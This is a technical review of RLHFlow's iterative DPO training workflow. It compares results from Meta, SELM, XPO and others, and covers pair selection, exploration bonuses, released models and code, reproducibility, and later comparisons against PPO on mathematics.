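Offline DPO on the starting model's own responses accounted for 46% of the total gain on both chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and refreshing the responses accounted for the rest. On Math500, a set of competition problems, offline DPO accounted for 56%. GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

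The chat experiment may exaggerate the benefit of refreshing the responses. It used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 updates, or about 47 passes, so the offline run trained on the same responses repeatedly. Choosing the best checkpoint on held-out prompts would have reduced the overfitting but not eliminated it. An offline run with RLHFlow's 60,000 prompts and two passes would have had less opportunity to overfit.

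The scores also overstate how much the answers improved, since part of the rise must come from the model learning what the judges reward. Responses grew longer during the online chat runs, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model's length bias. They divided out length when choosing checkpoints but did not change the training.

An RLHFlow round has about 312 updates, so the loop refreshes its responses much less often than any of Meta's online or semi-online runs. The mathematics results suggest that this may do little harm, since refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. For chat, Lanchantin and colleagues found refreshing every 100 updates too unstable with their settings, but they used so few prompts that the model made about three passes over stale responses, compared with two in RLHFlow.

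*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) offers a mechanism for these gains. It proves, for a simplified setting, that a DPO update does not change the probability of a good response that could not have appeared in the data. In a real network, an update to one response also affects similar ones, so the probability can still move, but only indirectly. Sampling from an improved policy makes better responses available as the preferred half of a pair, so the loss can reinforce them directly.

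### The algorithm, the prompts and the reference policy

Meta's experiments also bear on RLHFlow's choice of DPO over reinforcement learning. Lanchantin and colleagues ran group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. GRPO scored 75.2% on AlpacaEval 2, 54.3% on Arena-Hard and 58.1% on Math500. Online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, lower on Arena-Hard, and about the same on Math500. DPO made the RLHFlow loop cheaper and simpler to run, but these results give little reason to think that it produced a better model than a well-tuned reinforcement learning method would have.

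The choice of prompts had a much larger effect. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they mixed mathematics problems into the same run, the score reached 57.3%, and the AlpacaEval 2 score, judged by GPT-4o, rose slightly from 62.8% to 65.6%. RLHFlow's prompts include reasoning problems from UltraInteract, which may have helped the main model improve on school mathematics. The comparison is loose because Meta's mathematics rewards came from checking answers, while RLHFlow's came from a reward model. Dong and colleagues used the same prompt collection throughout, so they did not test its effect.

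Keeping the SFT model as the reference policy has a sound theoretical basis but is not always safer in practice. In Meta's mathematics runs, combining a fixed reference policy with faster training made responses more likely to collapse to very short ones, and the reward on held-out problems fell as they did. Updating the reference policy alongside the generating policy reduced this risk. RLHFlow's responses grew too long instead, and it trained for far fewer updates than a typical online run, so Meta's finding does not show that RLHFlow's fixed reference was a mistake.

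### Choosing the pair

RLHFlow trains on the best and worst of its sampled responses, and Dong and colleagues did not test any other way of choosing pairs. Xiao and colleagues tested alternatives in a single round of DPO, using UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM, RLHFlow's later reward model. They took 200 responses to each prompt and selected those at seven points in the reward distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. They then trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairs of points, for each of four starting models.

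A wide reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses improved results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 34.6% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on pairs whose preferred response was two standard deviations above the mean reward and whose rejected response was one above it. Changing only the rejected response, to one two standard deviations below the mean, raised the score to 48.2%. That 13.6-point difference is larger than the main model's 8.8-point lead over its offline baseline. If the Nectar pairs had narrower gaps than RLHFlow's, the pairing rule alone could explain much of that lead.

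But the gap can also be too wide. These results are for DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 5 | Worst of 5 | 48.2 | 35.2 |
| Best of 400 | Worst of 400 | 42.0 | 34.5 |
| Best of 400 | Worst of 5 | 49.1 | 37.3 |

The scores in the first row come from an earlier paper by Yu Meng and colleagues, so small differences from the other rows mean little. The second and third rows differ only in the rejected response, and using the worst of 400 responses as the rejected one lowers the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.1 points.

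Pairs of the overall best and worst responses had the lowest training loss of the six pairings whose loss Xiao and colleagues recorded, yet they did not produce the best policy. The low loss suggests that the two responses were easy to tell apart. The worst of 400 normally distributed rewards is on average about three standard deviations below the mean. A response with a reward that low may be garbled or off topic, and the policy learns little from avoiding it because it rarely writes anything so bad.

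The recommended position for the rejected response, about two standard deviations below the mean, does not seem critical. Xiao and colleagues use the worst of five responses as a practical substitute, although under a normal distribution it is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. RLHFlow's worst of eight falls between these two positions. A developer using more compute for sampling could choose the preferred response from the full set and the rejected one as the worst of a small subset.

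Experiments on mathematics suggest the same thing. *TPO* (2024) paired correct solutions from Qwen2-7B-Instruct with incorrect ones whose average reward varied, and DPO did best when the incorrect solutions had moderate rewards. Incorrect solutions with high rewards were too similar to the correct ones for DPO to learn from easily. *TPO*'s own method, which trains on ranked lists of several solutions, beat every version that used pairs.

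Using more of the samples does not always help, though. Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct solution with every incorrect one and found no substantial difference from using one random pair, so RLHFlow may not lose much by discarding at least three-quarters of its responses after ranking them.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 22.9% on AlpacaEval 2 before this training, and a single round on its own responses more than doubled that, to well above the 31.3% that RLHFlow's main model reached after three rounds. A good reward model and well-chosen pairs can therefore produce a very large benchmark gain in one round. The starting model, the prompts and the reward model all differ from RLHFlow's, so the comparison doesn't show that one round is better than three.

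### Adding an exploration bonus

RLHFlow relies on random sampling to find new kinds of responses. In May 2024, the month of the workflow paper, three groups separately proposed adding a term to the DPO loss that encourages the policy to look further afield. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call their version XPO. In the notation used for DPO above, it minimises

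$$\underbrace{-\sum_{(x,a^w,a^l)} \log \sigma\Big(\eta\,\big[h_\theta(x,a^w) - h_\theta(x,a^l)\big]\Big)}_{\text{DPO loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\alpha \sum_{(x,\tilde a)} \log \pi_\theta(\tilde a|x)}_{\text{exploration bonus}}.$$

The responses $\tilde a$ come from the SFT model, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of its example responses, but the bonus has the opposite sign, so training lowers the probability of responses that the SFT model already writes and leaves more probability for others.

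The bonus is a form of optimism, the principle of acting on the most favourable view that the data allow. To see the connection, rearrange the formula that DPO uses for the reward:

$$\eta \log Z(x) = r^*(x,\tilde a) - \eta \log \frac{\pi^*(\tilde a|x)}{\pi_0(\tilde a|x)}.$$

The left-hand side is the highest value of the objective that any policy can reach on the prompt. For a given reward, the less likely the policy is to generate $\tilde a$, the higher this implied value is. Among policies that fit the comparisons equally well, the bonus therefore favours one that implies better responses than the SFT model's exist. If they don't, the unfamiliar responses will lose new comparisons, and the DPO loss will shift the policy away from them.

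Suppose the SFT model answers a question with a bare definition 99% of the time and adds a worked example 1% of the time. Only 2% of randomly sampled pairs include a worked example, so nearly every comparison is between two bare definitions, and the policy learns little about whether people like examples. If the bonus lowers the share of bare definitions to 90%, a worked example appears in 19% of pairs.

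RLHFlow handles this case fairly well by sampling more. With eight responses per prompt, there is a 7.7% chance that at least one has a worked example, so about 1,500 of 20,000 such prompts would have one. But eight samples won't find a response with a probability of one in a billion.

Xie and colleagues prove that such failures can happen. In a constructed problem with two possible responses, online DPO can remain well short of the best policy for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\eta)}$ comparisons, which is about 134,000 when $\eta = 0.01$ but only six when $\eta = 0.05$. The result requires $\eta$ to be below 0.087, and RLHFlow's value of 0.1 is slightly above that limit. This doesn't prove that RLHFlow is safe from such failures, because the effect of $\eta$ also depends on the scale of the rewards, but the delay in the example is long only at much weaker KL penalties.

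XPO takes one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the SFT model. Xie and colleagues warn that taking both from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration when $\eta$ is small. The SE-POPO researchers found the reverse in their test with the RLHFlow code.

In an evaluation they call preliminary, Xie and colleagues report that XPO matched the performance of several forms of iterative DPO, including RLHFlow's, with significantly less preference data. Needing less data is less useful in the RLHFlow loop than it would be if people provided the labels, because a reward model labels new responses and this takes only some computing time.

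Shicong Cen and colleagues proposed a similar bonus in value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO). VPO also covers offline training, where the bonus term changes sign and makes the policy cautious about responses the data don't cover. Xie and colleagues note that VPO's theoretical guarantee is limited to linear rewards and depends exponentially on the KL coefficient, but that exploration also helped in its experiments.

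*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest measurement of what a bonus adds to iterative DPO. Its method, SELM, uses nearly the same loss as XPO but updates the reference policy after each round. For each UltraFeedback prompt, the policy generates one new response. PairRM, the small ranking model that Snorkel AI had used, ranks it alongside the two responses already in the dataset, and the best and worst become the preference pair. The researchers tuned the settings for plain iterative DPO, then reused them for SELM.

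These are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores, averaged over three runs:

| Model and method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, iterative DPO | 15.41 | 20.53 | 22.12 | 22.19 |
| Zephyr-7B, SELM | 15.41 | 20.52 | 21.84 | 24.25 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, iterative DPO | 22.92 | 30.89 | 33.91 | 33.17 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SELM | 22.92 | 31.09 | 33.53 | 34.67 |

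The Zephyr model had already been through one round of ordinary DPO. By the third round, iterative DPO without the bonus had gained 6.8 points over the starting model on Zephyr and 10.3 on Llama. SELM led it by a further 2.1 points on Zephyr and 1.5 on Llama. On MT-Bench, SELM's lead was 0.15 points for Zephyr and 0.07 for Llama.

SELM outperformed iterative DPO only in the third round, when iterative DPO had stopped improving. Random sampling may find the easy improvements first and then run out of new ones, but the differences are too small to establish this. With 805 prompts, a gap of one or two points could be due to chance in which prompts were selected. The bonus also needs tuning. A very small $\alpha$ made SELM behave like iterative DPO, and a large one made it too optimistic to work well.

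In the plain DPO rows for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the first round produced 8.0 points of the final 10.3-point gain, and the third slightly lowered the score. Three rounds may therefore have been close to the useful limit for that setup. RLHFlow used entirely new responses and a stronger reward model, so its limit could be higher.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues suggest that their bonus could be added directly to RLHFlow's workflow, although they did not start from RLHFlow's models. Dong and colleagues revised their public code to offer the bonus as an option, and they refer readers to the XPO, SELM and VPO papers for results.

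## What was released, and can the results be reproduced and reused?

Salesforce and RLHFlow released nearly every part of the workflow. The main exception is the data generated during training. RLHFlow's *Online RLHF* collection on Hugging Face contains neither the responses the policy generated in the three rounds nor the preference pairs built from them, so anyone who wants to study such pairs has to generate new ones.

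| Component | Public release |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning data | A second-version mixture of 2.32 million rows |
| SFT models | One from Salesforce, and two versions from RLHFlow |
| Preference data | Individual datasets in a common format, and ready-made mixtures |
| Prompts | The full collection of 179,000, and nine sets of about 20,000 |
| Judges | The reward model, the preference model and ArmoRM |
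| Policies | The main model, the concise model, an unofficial RLHFlow checkpoint, and three checkpoints from a later run |
| Code | One repository for reward models and one for the online loop |

The first three prompt sets, from May 2024, match the project's three rounds. RLHFlow added six more in June. The nine sets contain about 179,900 prompts, so they appear to cover the whole collection. A developer could run nine rounds without repeating a prompt.

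The training data are harder to match to the paper. The only supervised dataset in the *Online RLHF* collection is a million-row copy of OpenHermes 2.5, which isn't one of the nine datasets that Dong and colleagues list. The second-version mixture is complete, but it came after the main model. For the reward model, the *RLHF Reward Modeling* repository recommends the preference_700K mixture, while the datasets in the paper total 849,000 pairs. Neither source explains the difference. A developer can avoid both problems by starting from the released SFT and reward models, but that tests only the last stage of the recipe.

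### Salesforce's models and RLHFlow's checkpoint

Two similar policies are easy to confuse. Salesforce published the main model, which started from Salesforce's SFT model, and RLHFlow published *LLaMA3-iterative-DPO-final*, which started from RLHFlow's. According to the RLHFlow model's page, "some license issue" was holding up the official release. The page's benchmark table gives the main model's scores, although this unofficial checkpoint is closer to the concise model.

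RLHFlow later tested the unofficial checkpoint and got 30.9% on AlpacaEval 2. The concise model's reported 38.1% therefore looks more like a result of the judge's settings than of the length penalty, although the two checkpoints are not identical, only similar.

The same measurements help with three other doubtful scores:

- The unofficial checkpoint scored 62.2 on TruthfulQA, which suggests that the disputed 62.2 in the workflow paper belongs to the concise model and 60.4 to the main model.
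- Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 51.7 on TruthfulQA, further evidence that the paper's 43.9 is a mistake.
- The unofficial checkpoint solved 31.3% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. Its score of zero on the hardest MATH problems on the Open LLM Leaderboard therefore probably reflects the format of its answers.

### Names and licences

Salesforce first published the main model as SFR-Iterative-DPO-LLaMA-3-8B-R, then renamed it LLaMA-3-8B-SFR-Iterative-DPO-R and renamed the SFT and reward models in the same way. On the Hugging Face page for the paper by Dong and colleagues, one comment lists the old address as the official release, and in the next a user asks why the repository was deleted. At least two users kept copies under the old name. One of these copies, TriAiExperiments' *SFR-Iterative-DPO-LLaMA-3-8B-R*, was made from another user's copy, so the Salesforce page is the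 safer source.

Salesforce doesn't explain the new names, but Meta's Llama 3 licence is a likely reason. It requires the name of any distributed model built on Llama 3 to begin with "Llama 3", and the old names began with "SFR". The main model's Hugging Face page lists this licence, as do Salesforce's pages for the concise, SFT and reward models. The page for the reward model, *LLaMA-3-8B-SFR-RM-R*, also states that the release is "for research purposes only in support of an academic paper".

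In November 2024, RLHFlow's GitHub page showed the permissive Apache 2.0 licence for the reward-model repository but no licence for the online loop. Without a licence, people can read the loop's code but have no clear permission to redistribute it or build it into a product.

### Running the loop

The RLHFlow instructions use three separate software environments because the programs for supervised fine-tuning, generation and DPO need different versions of the same packages. After supervised fine-tuning, which a developer can skip by downloading a released SFT model, a round has three steps:

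1. **Generation.** The vLLM program loads the policy on each of eight GPUs, and each GPU answers one-eighth of the prompts. A short script merges the eight output files. Alternatively, the GPUs can run as servers that answer requests from a single script.
2. **Annotation.** A script named get_rewards.py loads the reward model and adds a score to every response.
3. **Training.** A script named run_dpo.py selects the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and runs DPO.

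The script run_loop2.sh repeats these steps automatically. Each pass has to load the newly trained policy for generation, and the script waits a minute for the servers to start.

Chat models are trained with special markers around each turn of a conversation, and these markers differ between models. The first version of the annotation script worked correctly only if the policy and the reward model used the same markers. A developer who switches to a reward model with different markers has to convert the text first. Otherwise, the script will run without an error, but the scores may be wrong because the reward model wasn't trained on that format.

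The workflow requires a moderate amount of computation. At sixteen responses per prompt, each round produces 320,000 responses, for a total of 960,000 over three rounds. These yield at most 60,000 pairs, so at most one response in eight is used in the DPO step. If responses average 500 tokens, the three rounds generate 480 million tokens. A server that produces 20,000 tokens per second would need just under seven hours, or half that with eight responses per prompt. A university group could also train a reward model from scratch. *RLHF Reward Modeling* reports that four 48-gigabyte GPUs can train a seven-billion-parameter model on texts of up to 4,096 tokens.

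### Where the code differs from the paper

The example commands demonstrate the code and do not reproduce the main model:

| Setting | Paper | Commands of May 2024 | Later commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | The project's SFT model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | RLHFlow's SFT model |
| Prompts per round | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Responses per prompt | 8 or 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Temperature | Half at 1.0, half at 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
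| Peak learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | In a configuration file |
| DPO training per round | Two passes | Up to 1,200 updates | In a configuration file |

The most important difference between the May 2024 commands and the paper is the starting policy. Running the commands unchanged would further train Meta's finished chat model, so a high score would show little about the open recipe. The amount of training also differs, since 1,200 updates on 20,000 pairs in batches of 128 would be almost eight passes through the data, compared with two in the paper.

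The pseudocode by Dong and colleagues samples half the responses to each prompt at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7, which means four at each temperature when there are eight responses. The example command generates four responses at 1.0, so it could be half of the real procedure, with a second run at 0.7 generating the other four.

It also leaves the number of training steps unclear. Each round in the pseudocode first trains a policy on the pairs from earlier rounds, then uses that policy to collect new pairs. The first round has no earlier pairs, so its policy is just the SFT model. Under a literal reading, three rounds would train the policy only twice and leave the last 20,000 pairs unused. RLHFlow's later run has a trained checkpoint for each of its three rounds, which suggests that the project ran DPO after every round.

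Anyone trying to reproduce the main model faithfully has to decide whether to rank eight or sixteen responses, and whether to train each round on all pairs so far or only on the new ones. Training should start from the Salesforce SFT model, not RLHFlow's, and use the reward model that Salesforce lists for the main model. A reproduction also needs a rule for choosing the final checkpoint, since Dong and colleagues chose theirs partly by a human evaluation that they don't describe in detail. The AlpacaEval 2 judge must use the configuration that gives the main model 31.3%, or the new score won't be comparable.

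### Has anyone repeated the result?

The closest thing to a reproduction comes from RLHFlow itself. The group first built a better SFT model. According to RLHFlow's *LLaMA3-SFT-v2*, it trained on the second-version mixture for two passes, with batches four times as large as before. RLHFlow uploaded the weights in September 2024, and a November note in the workflow paper announced them. The group then ran three rounds of iterative DPO from this model. RLHFlow reports these scores:

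| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | MATH | GSM-8K | HumanEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT version 1 | 12.5 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 63.4 | 53.5 |
| Unofficial checkpoint, from version 1 | 30.9 | 31.3 | 82.1 | 64.0 | 62.2 |
| SFT version 2 | 12.7 | 41.1 | 83.4 | 66.5 | 53.9 |
| Version 2, round 1 | not reported | 43.0 | 85.3 | 63.4 | 59.6 |
| Version 2, round 2 | not reported | 43.8 | 84.8 | 67.1 | 63.3 |
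| Version 2, round 3 | 31.3 | 44.4 | 85.3 | 68.3 | 64.7 |

The chat gain recurred in a second run, where three rounds raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 18.6 points to 31.3%, the same as the main model's score. This is encouraging evidence that the main model wasn't a lucky run, but the same group did both runs, and its instructions don't specify which reward model or how many responses per prompt the second run used.

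Longer answers recurred too. The average length on AlpacaEval rose from 1,175 to 2,157. (RLHFlow labels the unit as tokens, but AlpacaEval normally counts characters.)

The second run also supports Dong and colleagues' view that a model's abilities come mostly from earlier training. Better supervised fine-tuning raised the MATH score by 11.1 points, while three rounds of DPO added only 3.3. Supervised fine-tuning had almost no effect on the AlpacaEval 2 score, but DPO more than doubled it.

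No outside group appears to have published a full rerun with the original SFT model, prompts and reward model. The SE-POPO researchers ran three rounds with RLHFlow's code, and the study of format bias trained RLHFlow's SFT model. Both changed the recipe to answer other questions, so they show that the code works for other people but don't confirm the 31.3% result.

Anyone who tries to reproduce the results now will be using old software. The instructions fix package versions, including vLLM 0.5.4 from 2024, and warn that NumPy 2 causes errors. Fixed versions make the old environment easier to rebuild, but they rule out most newer models. According to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source code, the online-loop repository was last changed on 28 December 2024 and had no commits in the year to June 2026.

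### Which parts people reuse

The reward model has stayed in use longer than the chat model. In one snapshot of RLHFlow's collection page, the reward model had about 6,590 recent downloads and the main chat model had 21. Most users of a chat model switch when a better one appears, but researchers often keep the same reward model so they can compare new results with old ones.

An early list in *RLHF Reward Modeling* names eleven research projects that used the group's models or code. They include Magpie, which generates training data by giving chat models an empty prompt, and DogeRM, which merges reward models with models that have specialist knowledge. As recently as December 2025, a Hugging Face user with a Columbia University affiliation uploaded a copy of the first-round prompts.

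### From chat to mathematics

The group itself reused the recipe mainly in mathematics, where a program can check the answer and the reward model's biases no longer matter.

In September 2024, Wei Xiong and colleagues published *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*. Their models solve a problem over several turns, writing code, running it and continuing from the output. Ordinary DPO would treat the whole transcript as the policy's response, although the policy didn't write the program's output. Their multi-turn version adds up the log-ratios only over the turns that the policy wrote:

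$$h_\theta = \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $a_t$ is the policy's text in turn $t$, and $s_t$ is everything before it, including the output of earlier code. The rest of the loss is unchanged. The method raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM-8K and from 46.1% to 51.2% on MATH.

The next project responded to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning with simple rule-based rewards. In February 2025, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked whether iterative DPO could train such a model more cheaply. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, and took problems from the MATH training set and a larger collection called NuminaMath. They used RLHFlow's loop, which pairs the best and worst responses, but replaced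 the reward model with a rule that checks the answer.

This removes a major weakness of the original loop, because longer or better-formatted solutions don't earn extra reward. The cost is that some problems teach nothing. If the rule only marks answers right or wrong, a pair needs at least one of each. With $n$ attempts and a chance $p$ of solving the problem, the probability of getting a usable pair is

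$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

The chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% when the policy solves the problem half the time, but only 34% when it solves it 5% or 95% of the time. As the policy improves, more of the easy problems drop out.

### The comparison with PPO

The mathematics project includes the PPO runs that the workflow paper lacked. It also tests RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on good responses and ignores the bad ones. RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1* reports these results, in percent:

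| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | AMC | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 23.3 | 65.4 | 47.5 | 9.9 | 23.4 | 33.9 |
| RAFT | 20.0 | 77.6 | 55.0 | 30.5 | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.7 | 76.8 | 62.5 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 47.0 |
| PPO | 43.3 | 79.4 | 62.5 | 33.1 | 40.7 | 51.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 20.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 30.5 | 35.6 | 44.4 |
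| Supervised fine-tuning, then iterative DPO | 30.0 | 84.4 | 62.5 | 33.5 | 48.4 | 51.8 |

When both methods started from the pretrained model, PPO beat iterative DPO by 4.8 points on average. AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, accounts for 3.3 of those points, with PPO solving 13 problems and DPO solving 8. But PPO was also slightly ahead on three of the other four tests and level on the fourth. Its lead was larger, at 50.5 to 44.1, when both methods trained only on 7,500 MATH problems. RLHFlow concludes that PPO is "still one of the most effective RL algorithms in this context".

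Iterative DPO matched PPO's average only after supervised fine-tuning. The comparison is unequal because PPO started from the pretrained model and might also have gained from supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 10.5 points of the improvement over the pretrained model, and DPO for the remaining 7.4.

The reported gains also depend on how the group measured the pretrained model. RLHFlow's model page for the project lists the pretrained model's average as 30.2, not 33.9, which makes every improvement over it look 3.7 points larger. The code repository's text lists an average of 50.0 for DPO after supervised fine-tuning, but the five scores in its table average 51.8.

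Another experiment added the loss term from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. The average was 46.2 with the term and 47.0 without it. The difference is too small to show that the term lowers the average, but there was no sign that the term helps.

These results qualify RLHFlow's original case for DPO. DPO was still simpler to run, but the group's own PPO runs did better on problems with checkable answers from the same starting point. Meta had compared online DPO and GRPO on Math500 and found almost no difference, so the size of the gap probably depends on the implementation and the amount of training.

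### Is iterative DPO still in use in 2026?

Open software still supports online DPO, but reinforcement learning is now used for much of what Online-DPO-R1 attempted. RLHFlow used Hugging Face's TRL library for its DPO step. The *TRL documentation* still describes the online DPO method of Guo and colleagues, which samples new responses at every training step, far more often than RLHFlow did.

OpenRLHF, another open training library, once had an iterative DPO script. An older copy of its feature list on Ecosyste.ms links the script to RLHFlow's repository. As of 2026, OpenRLHF's documentation groups DPO with supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling, separately from the reinforcement learning methods that are the library's main focus.

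RLHFlow has moved in the same direction. Its later projects include Minimal-RL and Reinforce-Ada, which builds on REINFORCE, a classic algorithm that raises the probability of each response in proportion to its reward. Development of Online-DPO-R1 soon stopped, and by early 2026 SourcePulse's *Online-DPO-R1* page showed no commits for ten months.

DPO is still common as a single stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 models, released in November 2025, with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHFlow's form of iterative DPO now serves mainly as a baseline for new methods and as a cheap way to train on a model's own responses without running a full reinforcement learning system.
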